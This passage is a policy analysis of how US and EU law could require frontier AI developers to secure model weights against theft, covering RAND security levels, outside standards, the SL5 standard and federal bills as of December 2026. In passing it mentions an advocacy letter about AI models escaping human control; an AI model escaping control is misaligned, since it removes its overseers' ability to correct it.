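RAND defined its attacker classes by people, time and money, and AI tools change how much each class can do with those resources. A criminal group with $1 million may become able to run operations that needed a state's budget in 2024. RAND warned that its estimates of which attacks were feasible could change substantially over time.

There are already signs of this. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that somebody had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system, which people had considered a high bar for an AI model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that models' progress on hacking tasks this year has been faster than the earlier trend.

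If models keep improving this quickly, a security test could go out of date within months, because a team that failed to reach the weights in spring might succeed in autumn by using a newer model.

Unlike a law that copied RAND's 2024 list of SL3 measures, a law that described the attacker by budget and staff would become stricter as AI improved, because the same budget would buy a more capable attack. Testers would need tools at least as good as those available to the attackers they imitate, so they might need models that the public can't use.

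Developers benefit from the same tools, because they can have their best models search for flaws in their own systems before outsiders get access to those models. AI agents could also run many more test attacks than human teams can. But a thousand attacks by one model wouldn't be independent tests, because the model would probably overlook the same flaws each time. A regulator that put 1,000 into the formula above would get 0.3 per cent and be far too confident in that result.

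### Enforcing a duty that nobody can fully check

Critics could object that a duty nobody can check will become a list of controls. Officials approving a developer's defences can't see whether a state's attack would fail, so they will look for controls they can see. DHS ended up doing this with chemical plants. The sample duty from Mitch and colleagues has the same tendency, because they expect its standards to aim for security roughly in line with RAND's SL3 and SL4, and an inspector would recognise those levels mostly by their listed measures. On this view, the legislature might as well publish the list instead of requiring developers to make a promise they can't prove they have kept.

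This is a fair description of how a developer would pass, but the two kinds of duty differ when a developer fails. Suppose a test team steals the dummy file by a route no one had listed. Under a prescriptive duty, the developer may have done nothing wrong. Under an outcome duty, it has to close the route even if every listed control was working. The penalty should probably be for failing to fix the problem rather than for failing the test, since developers would otherwise have a reason to prefer weak testers.

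A regulator could also record specific test results instead of declaring a developer secure or insecure. For example, it could record that a developer meets the SL4 benchmark, has withstood three long attacks by a government team, and noticed a copied file within two days. Three failed attacks are still consistent with an attack success rate of up to 63 per cent, so this record would be far from proof of security. But it would be much better evidence than a review of documents, and officials could require more of it for models that would do more damage if stolen.

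Liability after a theft can lead developers to fix weaknesses that inspectors miss, because developers know more about their own shortcuts than an auditor does and a large penalty gives them a reason to act on that knowledge. However, liability works poorly when thefts are seldom detected. In the earlier invented example, a theft cost outsiders $45 billion. If only 30 per cent of thefts were detected, the penalty would have to be $150 billion for the developer's expected payment to match that harm, and the developer might well go bankrupt before paying it. A smaller penalty would still encourage developers to fix weaknesses that are obvious and cheap to fix. To secure the expensive defences that might stop a state, the regulator would have to rely mainly on repeated tests and on its power to make developers act on the results.

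## Writing outside security standards into frontier AI law

A regulator that struggles to judge a developer's defences could take its requirements from an outside standard written by people with more expertise. In 2011 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, noted that agencies had issued thousands of regulations that incorporate outside documents. For model weights, the main difficulties are choosing how the law should refer to the standard and finding one that is ready to use.

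### The wording of the reference

A hypothetical Weight Protection Standard, first published in January 2027, requires two employees to approve any copy of the weights made through the storage system. In January 2029, a second edition extends the requirement to debugging tools because an engineer at one company used such a tool to take model weights. A month later, one developer has complied fully with the first edition but ignored the second. Its legal position depends on the wording of the clause that writes the standard into law.

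| Method | Clause | Developer's position in February 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed edition | "A developer shall comply with the Weight Protection Standard, first edition, January 2027." | Complies until the legislature or regulator adopts the second edition |
| Latest edition | "A developer shall comply with the current edition of the Weight Protection Standard." | In breach since the day the second edition appeared |
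| Presumption | "The regulator shall presume that a developer that complies with the first edition has taken reasonable measures, unless the evidence shows otherwise." | Probably complies, but the regulator can argue that everyone knew about debugging tools |
| Safe harbour | "No one may recover damages for a theft of weights from a developer that followed the current edition, or the previous edition for up to a year after its replacement." | Safe from lawsuits until January 2030 |
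| Disclosure | "A developer shall publish a description of how it takes account of national and international standards." | Complies if its description is accurate, even if it says that it rejected the second edition |

The first two clauses have the same faults that the defense department encountered with SP 800-171. A presumption is more flexible, because a developer can protect its weights in another way and show that its method works. The Federal Register notice *Incorporation by Reference* summarises a petition that interpreted federal policy as favouring this non-binding use of standards. But the words "unless the evidence shows otherwise" are important, because if the law treated compliance as conclusive proof, the regulator could do nothing about the debugging tool until someone changed the clause.

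Ohio has had a safe harbour for ordinary data breaches since 2018. A company that customers sue after a breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as SP 800-53 or the ISO 27000 family. When the framework is revised, the company generally has a year to conform to the new version. The safe harbour costs the state little, but its value to a company depends on the lawsuits it helps the company defeat. Few people harmed by a stolen model could win a lawsuit against its developer, so a developer might not spend much to qualify for this protection.

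California chose the disclosure method. SB 53's clause on standards and industry best practices names no document, so it won't go out of date. It leaves the choice of edition to the developer, who may not have thought about it. If a developer promises in its framework to follow "SP 800-53" and NIST then revises the catalogue, the developer and the attorney general could disagree about which version the promise covers.

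### Limits on borrowing

American courts object when a legislature lets private parties make binding law. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down an act that let most of the coal industry set hours and wages for the rest. Courts have since allowed private bodies to advise or propose rules as long as a public agency makes the final decision. Adopting a fixed edition of a standard easily satisfies this test, since officials can read the text before they adopt it.

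Referring to a standard's latest edition is riskier than naming a specific one. Pennsylvania's workers' compensation law required doctors to measure injuries using the "most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. The association published two new editions after the law passed, and in 2017 the state's supreme court struck the provision down because the legislature had let a private body change the law. The next year, the legislature passed a replacement that named one edition. Courts in some other states are more tolerant of such references. The problem is smaller if the standard comes from NIST, a public agency, though a state that adopted NIST's future revisions in advance would still be bound by decisions it didn't control.

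Federal agencies face a stricter rule. Under 1 CFR part 51, reproduced in the Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2018), the office's director must approve each document an agency incorporates, and each approval covers a single edition. The current eCFR text still requires the agency to state the document's title, date and edition. To adopt a revision, the agency must publish a notice, amend its regulation and file a copy of the new text. An agency therefore can't use the "latest edition" clause in the table. Part 51 governs agencies' regulations, so Congress could still write automatic updates into a statute.

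Part 51 also presumes that an agency's own publications are unsuitable for incorporation. This could be a problem for the possible AI regulator that Mitch and colleagues describe, which would be within the Department of Commerce, as NIST is. If the Office of the Federal Register treated the two as the same agency, the regulator would probably have to print NIST's controls in full in its own rule. That would be tedious but workable, since NIST's publications are free to copy.

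Private standards are harder to publish, because their owners often sell them. An incorporated document must be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. A frontier developer can afford any standard, but journalists and outside researchers also need to know what the law requires. In *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org, Inc.* (2023), the D.C. Circuit held that a non-profit made fair use of incorporated standards when it posted them online non-commercially without permission. The court found only equivocal evidence that the posting harmed the market for the standards. The decision protects people who share the text, but it doesn't require the owners to provide it for free. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case brought by the same non-profit, and found an overriding public interest in the release of four toy-safety standards.

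Public access to a security standard need not help thieves much. NIST leaves blanks in many of its controls for organizations to fill in. A published standard written this way can require a limit on outgoing data while each developer records its own limit in a confidential document. But the blanks make the standard harder to enforce unless the regulator can see and reject what developers fill in.

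### What the existing standards cover

Mitch and colleagues found that the security frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft drew on sources including SP 800-53, SOC 2 and RAND's security levels. The newest candidate is the first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which is meant for RAND's highest level.

| Document | Who wrote it | Drafted for audits? | Attacker it addresses | Main omission for weights |
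|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | NIST, mainly for federal systems | Yes, with companion test procedures | None in particular | Controls specific to AI |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Experts from national standards bodies | Yes, for accredited certifiers | Whichever the company's risk assessment identifies | A minimum level of protection |
| SOC 2 | The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants | Yes, for accountants | Whichever the company's risk assessment identifies | A fixed list of controls |
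| RAND's security levels | RAND researchers | No | Five classes, from amateurs to leading states | Tests that an inspector could apply |
| SL5 standard | A task force with members from AI companies and government | Only partly | The most capable states | Most ordinary controls, and outside accreditation |

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls and enhancements. One of them, dual authorization, requires two people to approve whichever actions the organisation lists, so a developer could leave copying the weights off its list. NIST also publishes three ready-made selections from the catalogue, for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm, and none of them includes dual authorization. Even a law that required the "high" selection would therefore let one employee copy the weights. To prevent this, the legislature or regulator would have to require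 dual authorization by name and specify that it covers copying the weights.

NIST is working on selections of security controls for AI, which it calls overlays. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, one of the five planned overlays is for AI developers, and the project covers model weights among other components. The title dates from October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The page lists only a concept paper from August 2025 and a January 2026 outline of the overlay for predictive AI. In the outline, NIST (2026) assumed that a breach would do moderate harm. That assumption may suit AI used to forecast sales, but it would be a poor starting point for a model that could help someone build a weapon. NIST could still assume a higher level of harm in the overlay for developers.

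ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 have many experienced auditors, which the AI-specific documents lack. An ISO certificate shows that a company assesses its risks, chooses controls and reviews them. The company can leave out a listed control if it justifies the decision, so the standard works much like a plan-based duty. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls for a particular system. A developer could obtain a clean report on the service its customers use without the accountant examining its research clusters. Either document could give a regulator useful evidence of ordinary good practice, but a legislature shouldn't treat it as evidence that the weights are safe from theft by a state.

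RAND's security levels do specify the attacker. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) presents the levels as definitions of security thresholds, with benchmarks for reaching them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) adapts the scheme to research secrets and calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". The framework describes the protection an organisation would probably need against a given attacker, and leaves the organisation to decide which secrets deserve it. A weight-security law would have to set out which weights need that protection. It could use RAND's description of the attacker and take the controls from another source.

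### The missing controls

Finding the controls somewhere else is harder than it sounds. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2, SL3 and SL4 with five existing documents, including SP 800-53 and the ISO guide that explains the controls in ISO/IEC 27001. Several important measures had no explicit standard:

- monitoring of how people and programs interact with the weights
- automated and manual attempts to steal the weights, as a test
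- continuing checks for compromise on every device with access
- high-quality decoys to catch intruders
- vetting of investors and others with influence over the company
- four independent layers of security

The existing documents often cover the general subject. SP 800-53, for example, includes penetration tests but doesn't tell testers to target a model's weights. The technical gaps should shrink as engineers gain experience. Other gaps may remain, because RAND's list also includes putting leak prevention above the organisation's other goals, and it is hard to imagine how an auditor would test that.

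The most serious gap is in standards for limits on outgoing data, since these limits rely on the size of the weights. Mitch and colleagues write that there is no consensus on best practice for these limits. They recommend pilot programmes, with interim guidelines until a formal standard is ready.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a project inside a non-profit, wrote the new *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 people are taking part, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and national security officials. The standard's web edition, updated in June 2026, contains 43 controls. Most are SP 800-53 controls with instructions added or blanks filled in.

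Any system with network access to the protected information must be inside a "Red Zone", a sealed area built to the rules for American intelligence facilities. Windows and wireless devices are generally banned, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Traffic between two sites must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one manufacturer's product isn't enough to expose the traffic. The weights are kept in enclaves that run only tested and signed code. Researchers can still try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with few privileges.

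The standard also makes the two-person rule more specific by requiring at least one approver of operations on the weights to come from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The developer still decides which commands need approval, so a regulator that adopted the standard would want to review the developer's list.

A legislature couldn't sensibly make this version binding as a whole. It covers only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and vetted staff, and leaves most ordinary controls to later versions. It sets no figure for how much data may leave the protected systems. It requires developers to screen incoming data for attacks on the model, but describes the best available defences as "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". Chips that meet its hardware requirements may not be available in time.

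Accreditation is another weakness, because a company's own chief security officer or site security manager would certify that a Red Zone meets the rules. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The defense department's experience with contractors' false scores suggests that self-certification wouldn't be enough for a legal duty. The standard also raises doubts about whether employers could carry out the required monitoring of staff under privacy laws in California and Illinois, two of the three states with frontier AI laws. Those states might have to amend their privacy laws before they could enforce a security law that required such monitoring.

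The standard's rules on electromagnetic leaks rely on two National Security Agency specifications, and its reference list links to copies of both on private websites. A federal agency that made those rules binding would also need to show that developers could readily obtain official texts of both specifications.

### Expertise, control and delay

People who run large clusters know which controls would stop a thief and which would only keep researchers from working. Mitch and colleagues argue that an industry-led body could use this knowledge to find cheaper, more effective measures and revise them quickly, but they warn that commercial interests may weaken security. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) similarly assume that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but that their incentives don't match the public interest. They recommend that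 lawmakers begin mostly with broad principles under close oversight and add specific rules as knowledge improves.

The SL5 standard is strict, which is evidence against the fear that developers will weaken any standard they help write. But it is voluntary. If a law made it binding, every participant would have a reason to dispute each expensive clause, as the nuclear industry did over which weapons to include in the design basis threat, the attack that plants must be able to defend against. The regulator should therefore decide which attacker developers must withstand, and keep the power to add controls that the standards committee leaves out. The committee could then concentrate on how developers can meet that requirement.

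Delay may be a bigger danger than capture. NIST's careful consultations produce standards that people trust, but Mitch and colleagues doubt that the process can keep up with AI development. NIST has started to publish early "zero drafts" to speed up the work, though these may lock in an approach before anyone knows whether it is the best one.

A law that depends on unfinished standards can be delayed, as happened with the European Union's AI Act. The Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and relies on European standards bodies for the details. Authorities presume that companies following the official standards meet the requirements those standards cover. In 2023 the European Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. The first high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026.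 An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 and the duties for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026.

The law allowed companies to meet the requirements without the standards, but they told lawmakers that they couldn't prepare without knowing the details. Lawmakers gave them 16 more months for the first group of duties and 12 more for the second, partly because the standards were late and partly because some governments had been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the law. Developers who wanted to postpone a weight-security duty could also argue that they needed to see the standards first, and those who sat on the standards committee would have some influence over how long the standards took.

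The postponement didn't cover the AI Act's security duty for the most capable general-purpose models. For that duty, the EU had already let developers rely on the Code of Practice until a European standard is ready. An American law could similarly order the regulator to issue interim controls on a fixed date, whether or not a standards body had finished. Interim controls would matter most for construction. The SL5 Task Force published an incomplete standard because it thinks developers must start preparing now to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A developer that waits for the final text may build its next data centre without the sealed rooms that the standard requires.

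## Competing designs for a weight-security law

Whether a law relies on interim controls or a finished standard, someone has to decide how much security is enough, and the main proposals for frontier AI disagree about who. Some would let the developer decide and require it to explain its choices, while others would have a government agency decide. A leading bill in Congress would leave much of the judgement to licensed private assessors. Most of these proposals cover AI risk in general and mention model weights only briefly, so their implications for weight theft are not obvious.

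### How specific a rule should be

Schuett and colleagues suggest choosing the level of detail for each requirement separately. Lawmakers first decide the maximum level of detail for a requirement, then whether the legislature, a regulator or a voluntary standards body should specify it. One law can therefore contain a broad principle on one subject and a detailed rule on another. The level of detail can also change over time. American nuclear regulators started with detailed rules to prevent meltdowns, but moved towards principles from the 1990s because the rules were burdensome and hadn't prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

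Their general advice to begin mostly with principles rests on seven assumptions about frontier AI. They accept that more detailed rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. Securing weights is one of nine safety practices they consider, and some of the assumptions fit it poorly.

They assume, for example, that many safety practices are still new. That is true of isolated networks for AI research, but companies have for decades restricted access to valuable files and required a second person's approval. They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. For weights, the opposite is partly true. An official could write a sensible two-person rule today, because Anthropic says it already has one. It is much harder to judge whether a whole security plan would stop a foreign intelligence service, and RAND's experts disagreed about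 that.

Another assumption is that regulators have limited expertise. Schuett and colleagues point out that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, and that this is certainly not true of AI. Knowledge about weight theft is more evenly divided, since developers understand their own systems better than officials do, but governments know far more about what foreign spies can do.

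Applied to weights, the method therefore supports detailed rules for ordinary controls sooner than the general advice suggests. It still supports a broad principle for defence against states, because nobody knows exactly which measures would be enough. The principle would leave developers unsure what the law required, but Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can handle such uncertainty, which seems right given their money and legal help.

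### RAND's ratings

Mitch and colleagues compared whole security regimes rather than single requirements. They studied seven American regimes, interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, and then outlined four options for AI developers.

Under the first of four designs, Congress would create an institute within the Commerce Department to enforce standards on every high-risk developer. The second would make good security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. Under the third, the industry would write its own standards and certify companies that passed an audit. Under the fourth, the government would offer willing developers intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting, but would impose no standards.

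| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The first two ratings are the same in every row, so the table contains a single trade-off between security and burden. The ratings are also judgements about regimes that don't exist. Mitch and colleagues evaluated the effectiveness of the older regimes only where they could, and they decline to call any of those regimes a best practice because some features may reflect political bargains rather than deliberate design.

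The "high" rating for government standards assumes that the government does the job well. The government also enforces HIPAA's standards, and auditors found widespread non-compliance. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge this problem elsewhere in the study, listing an overseer's authority, resources and expertise among the things a regime needs to work. A poorly staffed regulator could impose most of the burden shown in the first row while providing much less of the security.

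They say the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous lawmakers think AI could become. Someone who expects catastrophic harm has reason to accept strict standards, while others may prefer certification or voluntary help. The government could also combine approaches, for example by vetting developers' staff and sharing intelligence while Congress debated standards.

### The case for disclosure first

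Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend California's approach in their November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early laws could entrench ineffective policies because AI changes so quickly, but delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. In their view, SB 53 eases the dilemma by leaving developers, which hold much of the expertise, to choose their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators learn enough to write better laws later. The researchers call SB 53 a critical first step and say it should not be the last.

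This argument works only if disclosure produces useful evidence. SB 53 produces little evidence about weight security, because developers can redact their frameworks and need not report most thefts. By 2029, California could have three years of published frameworks and still not know how many people at each developer can copy the weights, or whether anyone has ever stolen them. Singer and his co-writers themselves say that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

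Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent assessment of AI, also opposes prescribing methods in statute. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". Fathom wants Congress to set one standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and license competing organisations to assess developers against it. Assessors could improve their methods without waiting for a new law, and the government could revoke the licence of an assessor whose work proved inadequate in practice.

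The threat of losing a licence would discipline assessors less when they review a developer's security than when they review a model. The public would probably find out if an approved model hacked a hospital. But if a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a developer whose security an assessor had approved, nobody might ever know, and the assessor would keep its licence.

### The case for government standards

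The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September 2026, asking for binding safety standards that the government would set and enforce (ARI, 2026). Their main reason is that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether AI companies follow good practice or even keep their own commitments on safety and security. They also want Congress to require independent audits and let states go further than federal law.

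The letter is mostly about AI models that escaped human control and doesn't mention stolen weights, but its main complaint applies equally to weight security. It demands binding standards but leaves the form of the duty open. Either a two-person rule or a duty to withstand a named class of attacker would satisfy that demand. The signatories also don't explain where the officials writing the standards would get their expertise.

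Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House of Representatives in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that he now proposes federal safety standards with independent verification and fines for violations. These proposals would do much more than require developers to describe their own practices.

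### The federal proposals in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, no federal statute specifically required AI developers to protect their weights from theft. The table classifies the main proposals by what they would do about weights.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Form of duty for weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a risk framework, undergo outside assessment and report incidents | Disclosure and plan-based, with minimum requirements from a regulator |
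| AI Incident Reporting Act | Report theft of weights, among other incidents, within seven days | Disclosure to the government |
| Senate "duty of care" talks | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm | Reasonable care, if it covers theft at all |
| American AI Security Act | Let the National Security Agency (NSA) test powerful models before release | None in the published account |
| Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act | Have the NSA build a security framework for sensitive AI systems | None on developers unless another law adopts the framework |
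| Executive Order 14409 | Invite developers to cooperate with national security assessments | None, because it is voluntary |

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. Officials would therefore learn of thefts that the state laws let developers keep to themselves, if the developers noticed them. Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would also make developers report theft of weights, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

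The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026)). ArcaMax reported that the broader discussion draft the two sponsors released in June required frameworks to cover how a developer handles the cybersecurity of unpublished weights. If the under secretary could only set how detailed that description must be, the Act would be a stricter SB 53. If the minimum requirements could include two-person approval, the Act would in effect impose a prescriptive duty. Trahan's office calls the rulemaking power "narrow", which makes the first reading more likely.

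The June draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan), would also have had licensed assessors judge whether a framework was adequate, not just whether the developer followed it. This would be a much harder test than Illinois's annual audit.

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power would seldom help with weak security, because officials can rarely show that a theft is about to happen. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to push companies to close security gaps earlier.

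As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). A state that required two-person approval could argue that a security control falls outside these categories, but it would probably have to win that argument in court. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep more protective state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

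In September, Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, discussed a broader duty that would make developers of the most capable models design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks (CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The proposal would have let the commerce secretary ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps and send auditors to test its products. Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable" (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026).

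A power to demand proof in advance would avoid the delay in the FTC's case-by-case approach. But a duty about product design doesn't clearly cover theft. A developer could argue that the number of engineers who can copy the weights has nothing to do with how it designed the model. If senators want the duty to cover weights, they should name weights in the bill.

The talks had stalled by 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. After the November elections, Cruz said he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

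As described in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the American AI Security Act provides for testing models rather than protecting their weights. Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill on 18 September to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The agency would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The results would help officials decide which models most need protection, but they wouldn't show whether anyone could steal one.

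President Trump has said that existing powers are adequate, and an episode from June partly supports him. Mills writes that the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed an export licence to transfer its Mythos and Fable models to foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The department was worried that the models' safeguards could be bypassed, not about theft. Anthropic couldn't exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it temporarily disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the restrictions after 18 days. The government can therefore restrict access to a model without a new law, but such an order doesn't make the weights harder to steal.

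Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump has suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so at least 11 senators from outside the Democratic majority would have to support the bill. A law requiring incident reports seems more likely to win their votes than one prescribing controls, since Republicans already sponsor the two reporting bills in the House.

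### Who could write or judge the rules?

Supporters of disclosure can fairly ask which officials know enough about security to do better than the developers. Both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate proposal would put the Commerce Department in charge. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates AI systems and develops voluntary guidelines. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the center for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The center's researchers are well placed to judge what a thief could do with a stolen model, and NIST, also part of the department, has long experience writing security controls, but neither specialises in catching foreign spies.

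The NSA knows how foreign intelligence services work, but it doesn't regulate companies. The Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, which Sens. Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced in 2025, would at least put that knowledge into a security framework (PYMNTS, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Aims to Strengthen US National Security Around AI*, 2025). This would be a better use of the agency's expertise than testing models, which the Commerce Department can already do. Commerce could then turn the framework into rules and inspect developers, borrowing NSA staff for the hardest judgements.

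By a rough calculation, such a regulator would need about 56 people. If there are six frontier developers and the regulator assigns four specialists to each to read plans and inspect systems, it would need 24 inspectors. If it also runs a test attack on each developer once a year, and each test occupies eight people for eight months (the length of the CISA exercise described earlier), the six tests would need four teams, or 32 people. At an illustrative $400,000 each, including overheads, the staff would cost about $22 million a year, less than a quarter of the sum in the June draft.

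The main obstacle is therefore likely to be hiring rather than funding. The government would have to find 56 people who understand both large computing clusters and state attackers, and developers can pay them more. The Carnegie report gives a small example of this competition. By the time it appeared, one of its writers had moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Many recruits would also need security clearances before they could see intelligence about the attackers, and the FRONTIER Act's 180 days would leave little time to get them.

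Private assessors wouldn't solve the shortage of experts. They could offer higher salaries, but they would recruit from the same small group, and the government would still need its own experts to tell good assessors from bad ones.

A disclosure law doesn't avoid the shortage of experts either. Officials wouldn't have to draft controls, but drafting is the easier part for measures that developers already use. They would still need experts to verify what developers say about their security. Without that expertise, officials would mostly have to trust developers' claims. The shortage is a good reason to start with a short list of familiar controls and to put off any rule presented as guaranteeing protection against the most capable states.

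Congress could also collect better evidence before choosing between these designs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House AI bill would have the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit the security measures protecting model weights. An audit of AI developers could show how many people can access each company's weights and which basic controls are missing. GAO would also have to hire or borrow specialists, and developers would have to give them access.
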